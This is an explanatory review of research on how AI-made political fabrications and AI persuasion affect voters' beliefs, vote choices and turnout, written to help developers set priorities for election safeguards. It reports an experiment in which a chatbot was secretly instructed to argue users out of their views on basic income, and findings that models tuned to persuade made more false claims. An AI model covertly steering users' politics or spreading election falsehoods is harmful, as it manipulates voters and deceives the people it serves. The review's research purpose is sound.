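# Which fabricated political claims move voters most, and which to defend against first

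## What counts as a synthetic political claim, and what it can change

A synthetic political claim is a false statement about politics or voting that reaches people through text, audio, images or video that AI made or altered. The best-known form is the deepfake, which is AI-made audio or video in which a real person appears to say or do something they did not. Ordinary users can now make realistic fakes with little effort. The companies that build the tools and the platforms where the fakes circulate have limited staff, so they have to choose which fabrications to stop first. It makes sense to choose based on how each kind of claim affects what people believe, whom they vote for, and whether they vote at all.

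Staffing is a constraint. Before the 2026 US midterms, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, assessed the large social platforms. According to its *US Election Platform Preparedness 2026* (2026), platforms had cut back outside fact-checking and their trust and safety teams (the staff who write and enforce content rules) and now rely on crowd-sourced and automated systems, which nobody has tested as the main safeguard in a fast-moving election. Two months earlier, 18 US lawmakers had raised a similar worry about Meta in Congressman Kevin Mullin's *Lawmakers Raise Concerns Around Social Media Deepfakes, Meta's Rollback of Election Safeguards* (2026).

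Developers are already making choices of this sort. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes a rule under which the company's image tools answer requests for pictures of election interference, or pictures that may discourage voting, with cartoon-style drawings instead of photorealistic images. Whether the voting process is the right subject for a special rule depends on how much damage fabricated claims about it do compared with other fabricated political claims.

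### The claim and the medium

People often confuse a fabrication's claim, which is what it asserts, with its medium, which is the form it takes. Two 2026 ads about James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas, show the difference. *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions* (Tuquero, 2026) reports that in one ad, an AI-generated Talarico reads out social media posts that the real Talarico wrote. In the other, he sings in favour of changing the gender of "all your offspring", though the real Talarico opposes gender reassignment surgery for minors. Both ads are deepfakes, but only the singing one misstates his views.

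Experimental evidence also suggests that the medium affects belief less than most people assume. In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger made new deepfakes with industry partners and a professional actor, then tested them against the same kind of misinformation in text and audio. The three formats were about equally credible. All were widely believed, with over 40% of a representative sample believing scandals that never happened, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*.

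This is awkward for the definition that the technology industry adopted in February 2024, when a group of companies announced a voluntary agreement, AI Elections Accord's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024), with commitments that ran through that year. It covers "convincing AI-generated audio, video, and images" that fake the appearance, voice or actions of candidates and election officials, or that give voters false information about when, where and how to vote. It does not cover text, so a company that screens only for the listed media will miss the same claim posted as a headline. Some developers, such as Anthropic, have only text to screen because they offer no models that generate images, video or audio (Bernard, 2026, *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*).

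The medium seems to affect how many people see a claim. Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2026), in *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*, ran an AI-image detector over 187,778 posts made on X, Bluesky and Reddit in the week of the vote. It flagged 5.9% of the images. Politically harmful AI images drew only 0.1% of all views on X, but realistic fabrications, those that could pass for news photographs, drew more views than most other political categories. The detector missed roughly a fifth of the fakes in a validation test, so the true share is probably somewhat higher.

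Livernoche and colleagues sorted what they found by apparent intent, into seven groups such as defamatory, conspiratorial, propaganda and benign. These groups are useful for describing what is on a platform but less useful for deciding what to stop, because "defamatory" covers both a rude caricature and an invented crime, and only the invented crime tells voters something false. Sorting by what each item asserts would separate the two.

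It also excludes a lot of harmless material. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) classifies political AI content by whether the AI use is obvious or hidden and whether the content promotes or attacks someone. It finds that influencers and consultants tend to choose obvious or promotional uses, which carry less legal and reputational risk. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) notes that research has concentrated on deceptive deepfakes and neglected routine uses, in a cycle when nearly $80 million has been spent on broadcasting AI ads. An AI-drawn campaign poster counts as a synthetic political claim only if it asserts something untrue. Content that is obviously AI-generated can still mislead, though. Hardly anyone will think that Talarico really sang that song, but some viewers may still come away with the wrong idea of his position.

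### Five types of claim

Sorted by what a voter would come to believe, synthetic political claims fall into five types.

- A party leader's changed position: the leader appears to reverse the party's stance on an issue, as in an invented video where a long-time opponent of a trade deal comes out for it.
- An endorsement or defection: a public figure appears to back a candidate, or a politician appears to break with their own side by backing an opponent, changing party or condemning their leader. A close relative is the run of deepfake celebrities telling Americans not to vote for Democrats, which Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026) described.
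- A scandal or extreme statement: a politician appears to have done something disgraceful or said something most voters would reject, like the Slovak party leader whom a fake audio clip of September 2023 depicted, in the Brennan Center's account, discussing how to rig the election.
- A false statement about voting, a candidacy or the count: one example is the robocall in a fake Joe Biden voice that, as Good Morning America reported, discouraged people from voting in New Hampshire's 2024 primary.
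- An ordinary policy argument: an AI-written post argues against a higher minimum wage, say, and backs the argument with an invented figure for job losses.

The policy argument relies on no one's authority and concerns no particular politician, so its effect is a rough baseline for what a persuasive message can do by itself. A faked leader or endorser adds an elite cue, a signal from a politician or party about what to think. Voters use these cues as a shortcut when they lack the time or interest to work through an issue. If a faked cue moves people no further than an anonymous argument does, there is little reason to guard against it specially.

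False statements about voting are the most varied group. They include wrong dates and places, a candidate's invented withdrawal, and a made-up election result. They also include fake evidence of fraud and fake evidence of danger near polling places, both of which Bernard lists among deceptive media but the industry accord's definition does not mention.

Some fabrications fit two types. The Slovak clip counts as a scandal because its claim is that a named politician plotted vote-rigging. A listener who believed it might well trust the count less, but that is an effect of the claim. A fake withdrawal in which the candidate also urges supporters to back a rival is harder to classify. It probably belongs with the false statements about candidacies, since a supporter who believes the withdrawal has a reason to abandon the candidate whether or not the endorsement persuades them.

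### What a claim can change

A claim can change five things about the people who meet it:

- factual belief, meaning whether they think the claim is true;
- their opinion of a politician, which surveys usually record on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100;
- vote choice;
- turnout;
- trust in the result.

The evidence suggests that voters who believe a fabricated scandal often don't think less of the politician or switch sides as a result.

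The clearest evidence that misinformation changes beliefs more than feelings comes from the last two months of the 2020 US presidential campaign. *Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections and Misinformation* (Coppock, Gross and colleagues, 2022) reports eight experiments with 17,681 people, using 21 pieces of misinformation that were circulating at the time and that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had debunked. For each topic, participants were randomly assigned to see nothing, the misinformation alone, or the misinformation followed by the fact-check. They then rated how sure they were that the claim was true or false, on a scale from 0 to 100, and how warmly they felt towards the people and groups it featured. Seeing the misinformation raised false belief by an average of 4.3 points but moved feelings by less than a quarter of a point.

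So people became somewhat more likely to believe a bad thing about a politician but liked the politician about as much as before. This result may not hold more generally, because the claims had been online for thirteen days on average, so some participants may already have seen them, and because most voters have firm views of presidential candidates by October. A little-known candidate for a state legislature has less of that protection. The experiments also measured feelings, not votes.

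Correcting a false belief can also leave broader attitudes unchanged. Nyhan, Porter and colleagues, in *Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously?*, showed people fact-checks of Donald Trump's statements about crime and jobs during the 2016 campaign. Even his supporters came to hold more accurate beliefs, but their attitudes towards him did not measurably change. Carey, Chun and colleagues (2024), in *The Narrow Reach of Targeted Corrections*, found a comparable result for trust. Debunking specific fraud claims about Arizona's 2022 governor's race did not change broader beliefs about election integrity.

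Political claims can change other outcomes without changing opinions. In a 2018 experiment in *"Fake news" may have limited effects beyond increasing beliefs in false claims*, people who read a single false political article became more likely to believe its central claim and to say they would vote. It made no difference whether the article favoured their own party. Their feelings towards the parties and the media did not measurably change. In *The Effects of Unsubstantiated Claims of Voter Fraud on Confidence in Elections* (Berlinski, Doyle and colleagues, 2021), people who saw real tweets in which prominent Republicans alleged fraud in the 2018 midterms lost confidence in elections, but their support for democracy itself did not fall.

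A false statement about voting can stop people from voting without changing their opinions. Someone who believes the wrong polling date, for example, can miss the election. The tiny effects on feelings that Coppock and colleagues found therefore offer some reassurance about fabricated scandals, but none about a fake notice from an election office.

### How researchers measure the change

Nearly all of these findings come from randomised survey experiments. Researchers randomly assign participants to a treatment group, which sees the claim, or a control group, which sees nothing or something irrelevant (a placebo). Everyone then answers the same questions. Because random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start, any difference in their answers beyond what chance would produce is the effect of the claim.

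In a typical study, Berlinski and colleagues surveyed 4,283 Americans in December 2018 and January 2019 and randomly assigned each person to see non-political tweets, four tweets alleging fraud, eight such tweets, or four such tweets followed by fact-checks. Doubling the number of fraud tweets made no measurable difference.

Random assignment helps separate the effect of reading untrustworthy news from differences between people who read it and people who don't. The 2018 "fake news" research used both observation and random assignment. Americans who visited untrustworthy websites on their own trusted the media less than other Americans did. But when the researchers randomly assigned people to read an article from such a site, their trust in the media did not fall. Distrust may lead people to these websites in the first place. One article may also be too little to show what months of reading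 would do, and the experiment can't rule that out.

Survey experiments also have weaknesses. Participants see material they might have scrolled past at home, usually answer within minutes, and report what they intend to do. Field experiments avoid much of this by studying people in the real world. For example, researchers might randomly choose which households receive a letter urging them to vote, then check official records to see who voted.

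That method suits genuine campaign messages but is nearly unusable for false ones, since it would mean deceiving voters during a live election. Ethics also limit survey experiments. Coppock and colleagues told participants the truth at the end of the first questionnaire because they could not be sure that everyone would return for the next one, so their data cannot show how long the effect of an uncorrected falsehood lasts. Estimates for fabricated claims therefore have to combine survey experiments on falsehoods with field evidence on true messages, though neither directly measures the effect of a false claim in a real election.

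Results come in different units, which are easy to confuse. A percentage point is the difference between two percentages. A candidate who rises from 48% to 50% has gained two percentage points, although the candidate's support has grown by about 4%. The 4.3 points in the 2020 experiments are an average shift along a scale of certainty, not the percentage of participants who became believers.

A standard deviation is the typical spread of answers in a sample, and researchers use it to compare studies that use different questions and scales. In the Berlinski experiment, four fraud tweets lowered confidence in elections by 0.147 standard deviations. If answers follow a bell curve, the median person who saw those tweets was about as confident as someone at the 44th percentile of the placebo group. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25, the drop would be a little under four points.

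For yes-or-no outcomes, the conversion depends on how evenly the choice splits. At a 50–50 split, one standard deviation equals 50 percentage points, so an effect of 0.1 standard deviations equals five points. At a 90–10 split, the same effect equals three points. The conversion holds only within a single outcome, so that 0.147 fall in confidence does not imply a seven-point fall in turnout.

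## Estimating how many votes a false claim can move

A fabrication's effect on an election depends on how many voters meet it, how many of them believe it, what believing it does to them, and how long the change lasts. Multiplying these gives a rough estimate:

votes moved = electorate × exposure × belief rate × effect if believed × persistence

The electorate is the number of people who would vote if the claim never appeared. Exposure is the share of them who see or hear it, and the belief rate is the share of those exposed who believe it. The effect if believed is the change the claim causes in believers' vote choice or turnout, in percentage points. Persistence is the share of that effect that remains on the day people vote.

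Suppose 1,000,000 people plan to vote and 10% of them, or 100,000, see a fabricated scandal. If 40% of those who see it believe it, that makes 40,000 believers. A three-point effect means that, on balance, three in every hundred believers change their vote, or 1,200 people. If half of that effect wears off by election day, the fabrication moves 600 votes.

The effect of 600 moved votes depends on whether those voters switch sides or stay at home. In a race where candidate A leads candidate B by 505,000 votes to 495,000, the margin is 10,000. Each A supporter who switches to B cuts the margin by two, because A loses a vote and B gains one. Each who stays at home cuts it by one. So 600 switchers would cut A's lead by 1,200, and 600 abstainers would cut it by 600. Neither is close to changing the winner. If all million voters had seen the claim and the other numbers stayed the same, it would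 have moved 6,000 votes. That would reverse the result if all 6,000 switched to B, but not if they all stayed at home.

A false claim can also do harm without changing the margin. For example, a false notice that keeps equal numbers of A's and B's supporters at home deprives all of those people of their vote.

The formula can overestimate the votes moved because it multiplies averages. If the three-point effect comes from an experiment on a cross-section of voters, it may be too high for the people who believe the scandal in a real election, since many of them will be B's supporters, who were never going to vote for A. The formula can also underestimate the votes moved, because it counts everyone who disbelieves the claim as unaffected, and even an obvious fake like the singing Talarico ad can mislead people.

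Most persuasion experiments measure the average effect on everyone who saw the message, without recording who believed it. That average combines the belief rate and the effect on those who believe it. In the example, 40% of 3 points is 1.2 points for each person exposed, before any fading. That is the number to compare with the benchmarks for ordinary campaigning.

### What ordinary campaigning achieves

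The best evidence on real campaigns comes from *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017), which analyses 49 field experiments, nine of them original. In these experiments, campaigns sent mail, phoned, knocked on doors or advertised to some voters and not others. The paper's best estimate of the effect on whom Americans choose in a general election is zero. Pooling the earlier experiments that reached voters in the last two months of a campaign gives an effect of 0.13 percentage points, or about one voter in 800. The largest effect consistent with the evidence is one voter in 175.

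The common explanation that rival campaigns cancel each other out can't account for the small effects here, because an opponent cannot reply only to the voters randomly assigned to the treatment group. Kalla and Broockman's explanation is that by the autumn most voters know which party each candidate belongs to and have already heard whatever a campaign could tell them. Few voters hold views that would pull them away from their party anyway.

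Contact many months before the election looks more effective, but the effect fades. In one experiment, television ads moved voters by 5.4 points immediately, but the effect was about zero when researchers measured it later. Campaigns do persuade people in ballot measures, where voters have no party label to guide them, and apparently in primaries, though the estimates for primaries vary widely. The same false claim may therefore move more votes in a primary than in a general election.

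Survey experiments on campaign ads, in which participants can't scroll past the ads, give somewhat larger numbers. For *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) ran experiments almost every week of the 2016 US presidential campaign from March to election day. Across 59 experiments, 34,000 people watched either one or two of 49 real campaign ads or a car insurance ad. The campaign ads moved vote choice by 0.7 points on average, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

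*How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) uses a much larger collection of tests. It covers every qualifying test of a candidate ad that US campaigns ran on the testing platform Swayable in 2018 and 2020, a total of 146 experiments on 617 ads with over 500,000 respondents. Because the collection is complete, campaigns could not withhold unfavorable results. However, all the ads supported Democrats or attacked Republicans.

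| What voters saw or received | Source | Average effect on vote choice (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign contact or ads, last two months of a general election | Kalla and Broockman | 0.1 |
| Earlier contact or ads, measured immediately | Kalla and Broockman | 2.1 |
| Earlier contact or ads, measured later | Kalla and Broockman | −0.6 (not distinguishable from zero) |
| Contact or ads about a ballot measure | Kalla and Broockman | 3.2 |
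| 2016 presidential ads, in surveys | Coppock, Hill and Vavreck | 0.7 (not distinguishable from zero) |
| 2020 presidential ads, in surveys | Hewitt and colleagues | 0.8 |
| 2020 ads for lower offices, in surveys | Hewitt and colleagues | 1.2 |
| 2018 ads for lower offices, in surveys | Hewitt and colleagues | 2.3 |

The fabricated scandal in the worked example, at 1.2 points per person exposed, has about the same effect as an ordinary 2020 ad for a Senate or House candidate. These survey figures are probably higher than the real-world effects. Hewitt and colleagues expect the same ads to have much less effect outside a survey, and Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) found only a small effect when they ran digital ads that drew 1.1 million impressions and compared votes across precincts.

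No type of message reliably works best. Hewitt and colleagues had research assistants code each ad for features that academics or campaign consultants think matter, such as negativity, new facts, testimonials, and attempts to make viewers angry or enthusiastic. These features explained very little of why some ads worked better than others. Some predicted stronger effects among the 2018 ads for lower offices, but not in 2020. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck likewise found that attack ads and promotional ads worked about equally well, and that it made little difference who paid for the ad or which party the viewer supported.

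In the 2018 races, the true effects of individual ads had a standard deviation of 1.5 points around an average of 2.3, so an unusually good ad could do twice as well as a typical one. In the 2020 presidential race, the standard deviation was only 0.3 points. Campaigns could find the better ads by testing them, but couldn't predict from theory which ads those would be.

Tone and style are therefore poor grounds for deciding which fakes to stop first. The archive is less informative about content. Real campaigns don't usually announce that the other side's candidate has quit the race, so tests of real ads cannot show how voters would respond to that claim.

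### Chatbots in surveys and in everyday use

Conversations with AI chatbots have much larger effects than ads, at least when researchers arrange the conversation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with statements about the issue on a percentage scale before and after. Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by about 8 points, and models told to supply facts and evidence moved it by almost 11.

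OpenAI's GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than when people read a 200-word message it had written, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. Both advantages were about three points, so the written messages must have moved people by roughly seven. The written messages are the closer match for a fabricated post, because readers can't argue with either. About two-fifths of the effect of a GPT-4o conversation remained a month later.

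Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than half a point on average. Training models specifically to persuade and prompting them to fill their arguments with information added more. The researchers checked 466,769 factual claims from the conversations and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make more of their claims false. A chatbot can therefore spread false political claims even if nobody has asked it to lie.

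These points measure agreement with a policy statement, often on an issue people rarely think about, so they don't translate directly into votes. Hause Lin and colleagues instead tested candidate preferences, in experiments around the 2024 US presidential race and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. Olejnik writes in *Weaponising AI for political persuasion* that a brief conversation with a chatbot shifted preferences more than professional campaign videos do.

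In all of these experiments, exposure is 100% because researchers recruit people to have the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a chatbot service with features like those of ChatGPT or Claude and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks to get used to the service, 3,160 people entered the experiment, which ran for another eight weeks in August and September 2026.

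The topic was universal basic income, a policy of regular cash payments to everyone without conditions. The researchers chose it because few Americans have firm views on it and because it comes up naturally in conversations about jobs and money. They randomly assigned participants to three groups:

- For 1,422 people, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's existing view of basic income whenever a conversation offered a natural opening, and at most once per conversation.
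- A control group of 1,106 people used the same chatbot without the instruction.
- Another 632 people also used the ordinary chatbot, and then at the end had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

The single open conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much as eight weeks of hidden persuasion (0.034). When the researchers treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote on a ballot proposal, the open conversation shifted the vote by 21 percentage points. The hidden persuasion shifted it by 1 point, which they could not distinguish from zero.

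Part of the reason is that many people never received the message. After five weeks, only a third of the hidden-persuasion group had been in a conversation that mentioned basic income. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. Even so, only 60% of the group ever encountered the subject, and it came up in about 3.4% of their conversations.

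Low exposure accounts for a factor of about two in the tenfold difference, and the weakness of a passing remark accounts for a factor of about five. The hidden instruction raised the share of people who heard the chatbot argue its assigned side by 51 percentage points. Dividing the instruction's average effect of 0.034 standard deviations by 0.51 gives about 0.068 standard deviations for each person reached, a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. A typical hidden attempt contained 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation. People who had more of these conversations were no more persuaded than people who had few.

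Users in the hidden-persuasion group were also somewhat more likely to call the chatbot biased and to think it was trying to persuade them, and they were less willing to keep using it or recommend it.

The experiment may overstate or understate what a real campaign could achieve. The researchers paid people to hold at least ten conversations a week and picked an easy issue, so a hidden campaign on abortion or a presidential race would probably have less effect. But they also deliberately kept the instruction mild and did not train the models to be more persuasive. They dropped a planned follow-up survey, so nobody knows how long either effect lasted. The chatbot also argued about a policy, whereas a fabricated claim asserts that something happened.

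The limiting factor was how rarely people discuss elections with chatbots, not the models' ability to persuade. In a separate test of the same two models, a single arranged conversation about basic income moved opinion by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.82 with Claude Sonnet 5. But Velez and colleagues classified only 0.7% of the conversations on their service as being about the 2026 midterms, and they cite Anthropic's figure of about 0.5% for conversations about elections or voting among American Claude users in late September.

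*How social media creators shape mass politics* (Chmel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment from the 2024 campaign that found larger effects from a different source, social media creators. The researchers recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 and encouraged some of them to follow five progressive-minded creators on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube between August and December. Some creators mostly made political videos, while others mostly covered subjects like food or fashion and occasionally mentioned politics. To get people to watch, the researchers offered some participants $20 for each fortnightly quiz they passed about the creators' videos.

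Participants with the quiz incentive watched 11 to 15 videos from each creator. Their political views moved left by roughly 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, three to six times the effect of Velez's hidden chatbot. Those who followed the political creators became several percentage points more likely to say they had voted for Kamala Harris. Turnout did not change. The creators who rarely discussed politics probably had a larger effect per political video, and their followers rated them as more trustworthy.

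The comparison is loose because some of these effects are measured against a group that followed non-political creators, and that group's views moved to the right over the same months. But both experiments ran for months among people using ordinary apps, so time alone can't explain why one worked better. The creators' followers watched whole videos from someone they had come to trust, while the chatbot's users got a sentence or two on a subject they hadn't raised. A fabricated clip usually gets only a moment of attention, like the chatbot's remark, but it could still benefit from viewers' trust in a creator or politician if they believe that person made it.

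### The case that AI has little effect on elections

Simon and Altay (2025) argue in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that generative AI did not do the predicted damage in the 2023 and 2024 elections, and that decades of research on persuasion had given good reason to doubt the predictions. In their view, politicians' own willingness to lie mattered much more.

The formula strengthens their argument. AI makes false claims cheaper to produce, but the number of false claims is not one of the formula's five terms. More fakes change the estimate only if they raise exposure, belief, the effect of belief or its persistence, and Simon and Altay see obstacles to each.

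Exposure limits how many votes a false claim can move. People have limited attention, and most get their news from a few sources they already trust. Those sources have little reason to publish fakes, since being caught could ruin them. The people who consume a lot of misinformation mostly seek it out, and the internet already offered them plenty before AI. If that was enough to satisfy their demand, producing more won't increase their exposure.

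Belief depends more on the source than on the quality of the picture. A poor video from an old phone will have more impact if the BBC shares it than a perfect one from an unknown account, because viewers trust the BBC to have checked it. AI can improve the video but can't give an unknown account the BBC's reputation. Makers of misinformation also already had Photoshop, old photographs with new captions and plain false statements, which were good enough for their purposes. Barari and colleagues similarly found that deepfakes are about as credible as the same claims in text or audio.

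Simon and Altay rely partly on Kalla and Broockman's estimate of zero effect on votes. They also cite two experiments. In one, 1.7 million persuadable voters received an average of 754 political ads over eight months, with minimal results. In the other, removing political ads from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election did not measurably change turnout or opinions of the candidates. Campaigns spent over $15 billion on the 2024 US elections. If that much money, with professional staff and years of testing, barely shifts voters, a fake video from a stranger seems unlikely to shift them.

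Simon and Altay also warn that focusing on deepfakes can draw attention away from attacks on journalists, intimidation of election officials and laws that keep people from voting, and that alarm about AI may itself reduce trust in democracy. In a later opinion piece, *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon repeats that AI is unlikely to shape election results significantly in the near future, though he thinks it could slowly wear away trust in institutions.

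Evidence from Velez and colleagues, which came out more than a year after Simon and Altay's paper, supports its main point. Even a company that controlled a chatbot and made some effort to create openings moved opinion very little.

### Why an average can miss a rare fabrication

The argument relies almost entirely on averages over ordinary messages. An average effect near zero across hundreds of ads is a good prediction for the next ad. It is a much worse prediction for a false claim that a candidate has dropped out, because none of those ads contained a similar claim.

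Kalla and Broockman argue that late campaign contact fails because it repeats what voters already know. They say their findings don't cover what would happen if a candidate actually changed position, which might well affect the result. A fabricated change of position is new information to everyone who believes it, but experiments on ordinary ads can't show whether it would move them.

Simon and Altay themselves give examples of large numbers of people changing their minds quickly. When Queen Elizabeth II died and when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, people accepted the news almost at once because trusted sources agreed. A fabrication normally lacks that support, but a false polling date or a false report that a candidate has withdrawn is also a plain factual claim that voters have no particular reason to resist and may not stop to check. Simon and Altay also accept that AI content could have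 more impact in "data voids", subjects on which little other information is available. A local race that no newspaper covers is a likely example.

Timing affects the formula through persistence. A false claim that spreads shortly before people vote has little time to fade, and fact-checkers have little time to respond. Brookings' *The impact of generative AI in a global election year* lists ways that AI content can do harm even on a small scale, including last-minute attempts to deter voters and invented events involving a candidate that are hard to debunk.

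Because the terms multiply, a fabrication can move far more votes than average without an extreme value on any one of them. In the earlier example, a fabrication moved 600 votes among a million voters. If exposure rises from 10% to 30%, the effect if believed from 3 points to 10, and persistence from 50% to 90%, while belief stays at 40%, it moves 10,800 votes, or 18 times as many. If they are all switches, the margin changes by more than two percentage points. These numbers are only an invented illustration, and nobody has documented a fabrication with this effect.

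Quiet elections also prove little about rare events. If a fabrication decided one national election in 200, 60 elections would include no such case about 74% of the time. The calm of 2024 is therefore strong evidence against the prediction that AI would upend elections everywhere, but we can learn little from it about whether AI could occasionally swing a close one.

The reply also has a weakness, because the terms are probably negatively correlated. Journalists and the candidate's campaign will rush to deny a claim shocking enough to move believers by 10 points, and many people who hear it will doubt it. A claim that spreads to 30% of voters will also reach fact-checkers. High values on every term should therefore occur together less often than if the terms were independent, but a claim that sounds routine, such as a change to polling hours, might avoid some of this resistance.

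So Simon and Altay are probably right about AI political content as a whole, and a developer who tried to block all of it would spend most of the effort on material that changes almost nobody's vote. The reply justifies only special protection against the few kinds of claim that could plausibly have a large effect on the people who believe them.

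## When a party's own leader appears to change position

Kalla and Broockman's near-zero estimates for late campaigning don't cover fabricated claims that a party's own leader has changed position. Political scientists have studied leaders' genuine statements for decades and broadly agree that supporters often adopt their leader's view of a policy. It is less clear whether a fabricated statement would work as well, or whether people who change their minds about a policy also change their vote.

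### Why supporters follow their leaders

One explanation is that voters use cues as shortcuts, to avoid having to study tariffs or pension rules themselves. *Who Gets to Come In?* (2025), a paper on attitudes to immigration, traces this idea to John Zaller's 1992 work on public opinion. It also cites Gilens and Murakawa, who concluded that cues are more likely to work when an issue is complex, when people know little about politics or aren't much involved in it, and when they think the cue matches their own beliefs. If this explanation is right, a fake statement would work on anyone who believes the leader made it and trusts the leader's judgement.

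Another explanation is that people adopt their party's position out of loyalty, because they see the party as part of who they are. MIT's *Have we become too partisan to be swayed?* describes a strong version of this theory, in which hearing the leader's position triggers party loyalty, which then distorts how people handle other information, especially information that favours the other side. If this theory is right, a fake would have the most effect on the leader's keenest supporters, even on familiar issues.

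Many people may also have no opinion on an issue until they learn where their party stands. Leeper and Slothuus (2016) tested this by surveying Danish voters before and during a referendum campaign, to see whether voters formed opinions after learning their party's position and whether those opinions matched it. If so, a fake would matter most on issues where voters don't yet know what their party thinks, because on a well-known issue supporters would already have an opinion and a reason to doubt the fake.

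All of these explanations can be true at once, but they imply different ways to undo a fake. If leaders mainly supply information, a fact-check from any credible source should help. If loyalty distorts people's reasoning, supporters may dismiss a journalist's fact-check but should still accept a denial from the leader, because the denial is also a cue.

### How far one statement moves opinion

Donald Trump took both sides of several issues during his presidential campaign, which gave researchers an unusual opportunity to measure the effect. Barber and Pope (2018), in *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, used his real statements in a survey experiment. According to BYU's *Does political party trump ideology?*, they randomly assigned 1,300 Americans to three groups and asked all of them about issues such as abortion, guns and the minimum wage. The control group saw no mention of Trump. A second group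 read that Trump supported the liberal position on each issue, and a third read that he supported the conservative one.

Many people moved towards a position after reading that Trump held it. The shift was largest among strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump, people who knew little about politics and self-described conservatives. They followed him whether the position was liberal or conservative.

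Leaders other than Trump also move opinion, though he may be a special case. In early 2018 Alexander Agadjanian ran a survey experiment with nearly 2,500 Americans, which he described for LSE (2020). Republicans read about a liberal infrastructure bill and Democrats read about a conservative free-trade bill. Half of each group also read that their own leader, Trump or Barack Obama, backed the bill. Some participants learned that other politicians in their party opposed it, and some read good reasons to reject it.

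Republicans followed Trump about as much when Republicans in Congress disagreed with him as when they didn't. Democrats followed Obama less when other Democrats objected, but they still moved substantially. Arguments against the bill made little difference to either group. Agadjanian had invented both bills, so participants read about a position their leader had never taken on a bill that didn't exist. That brings this experiment closer than most to testing a fabrication, but participants had little reason to doubt what they read, unlike viewers of a suspicious video online.

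Clifford, Leeper and Rainey, who tested 48 policy issues, provide the best general estimate of the effect of a party cue. People who learned their party's position were about 8 percentage points more likely to agree with it at least somewhat, but the effect was only about 3 points on issues where most people already knew the position. *Party over Pocketbook?* (Slothuus and Bisgaard, 2021) uses this general estimate as its benchmark.

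That smaller figure probably understates how much parties can influence opinion. If participants learned the party's position from the news long before the survey, it has already influenced them, and the experiment measures only the remaining effect. Slothuus calls this problem "pretreatment" in *Assessing the Influence of Political Parties on Public Opinion*. Nobody has heard a fabricated reversal before, so its effect on people who believe it may be closer to 8 points than to 3, even on a familiar issue.

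Experiments on COVID-19 vaccination, about which many Republican voters were sceptical, tested cues about personal behaviour. In *Effects of political versus expert messaging on vaccination intentions of Trump voters*, Robertson, Bentele and colleagues (2021) cite polls suggesting that these voters trusted Trump more than experts for medical advice. They showed some of 387 unvaccinated Trump voters a real video of him endorsing the vaccine. Those who watched it were 85% more likely than the control group to say "yes" rather than "no" when asked if they would get vaccinated.

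A leader's cue can have the opposite effect on people who don't support that leader. Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Endorsements vs. information*, asked 14,946 Americans in October 2020 how likely they would be to take a free and effective vaccine, and varied who had endorsed it. Trump's endorsement increased intentions among strong Republicans but reduced them among Democrats, lowering them by 9 points overall. By the spring of 2021, endorsements by Joe Biden and Obama reduced intentions among people who were still unvaccinated by about 10 and 11 points, and the researchers couldn't find a clear difference between the parties. Unvaccinated Democrats may have been only weakly attached to their party by then, or any politician's endorsement may have made them more suspicious of the vaccine.

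### What happened when parties really reversed

Survey experiments usually measure the effect of a sentence or two. Parties rarely reverse their position on a major issue, and when they do, researchers usually haven't measured opinion beforehand. Slothuus and Bisgaard (2021) had, in *How Political Parties Shape Public Opinion in the Real World*, because they expected Danish parties to announce dramatic welfare cuts after the 2008 financial crisis and surveyed the same people five times in 2010 and 2011.

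Two surprise announcements in Denmark set out plans to halve a widely used unemployment insurance programme and abolish a popular early retirement scheme. The Liberal Party, which led the government, changed its position on both, according to Aarhus University's *When parties change their position, voters follow*. Supporters of the parties that switched moved about 15 percentage points towards the new position, compared with similar people whose party had not switched. Many went from opposing the cuts to supporting them. For one of the reforms, the surveys before and after the announcement were less than two months apart, which left little time for other events to explain the change.

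In December 2020, Finland's centre-left government removed a benefit that carried older unemployed workers through to retirement, although its own voters had mostly opposed the idea. Nemčok, Wass and Vesa surveyed the same people in September 2020 and February 2021 for *Partisan Influence on Policy Preferences in Retrenching the Welfare State* (2025). Support for removing the benefit rose by 17 to 22 points among voters for every governing party except the Left Alliance, where it rose by 6. Neither people's own left-right position nor being employed and close to retirement age made a clear difference.

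Only part of that rise was due to the party cue, because opposition voters also became more favourable. When the researchers followed individuals over time, support rose by 13.3% of the answer scale among government voters and 4.3% among opposition voters, so the party's influence accounted for about 9%. That may be slightly too high, because the analysis excluded people who changed party between the surveys, some of whom may have switched because of the cut.

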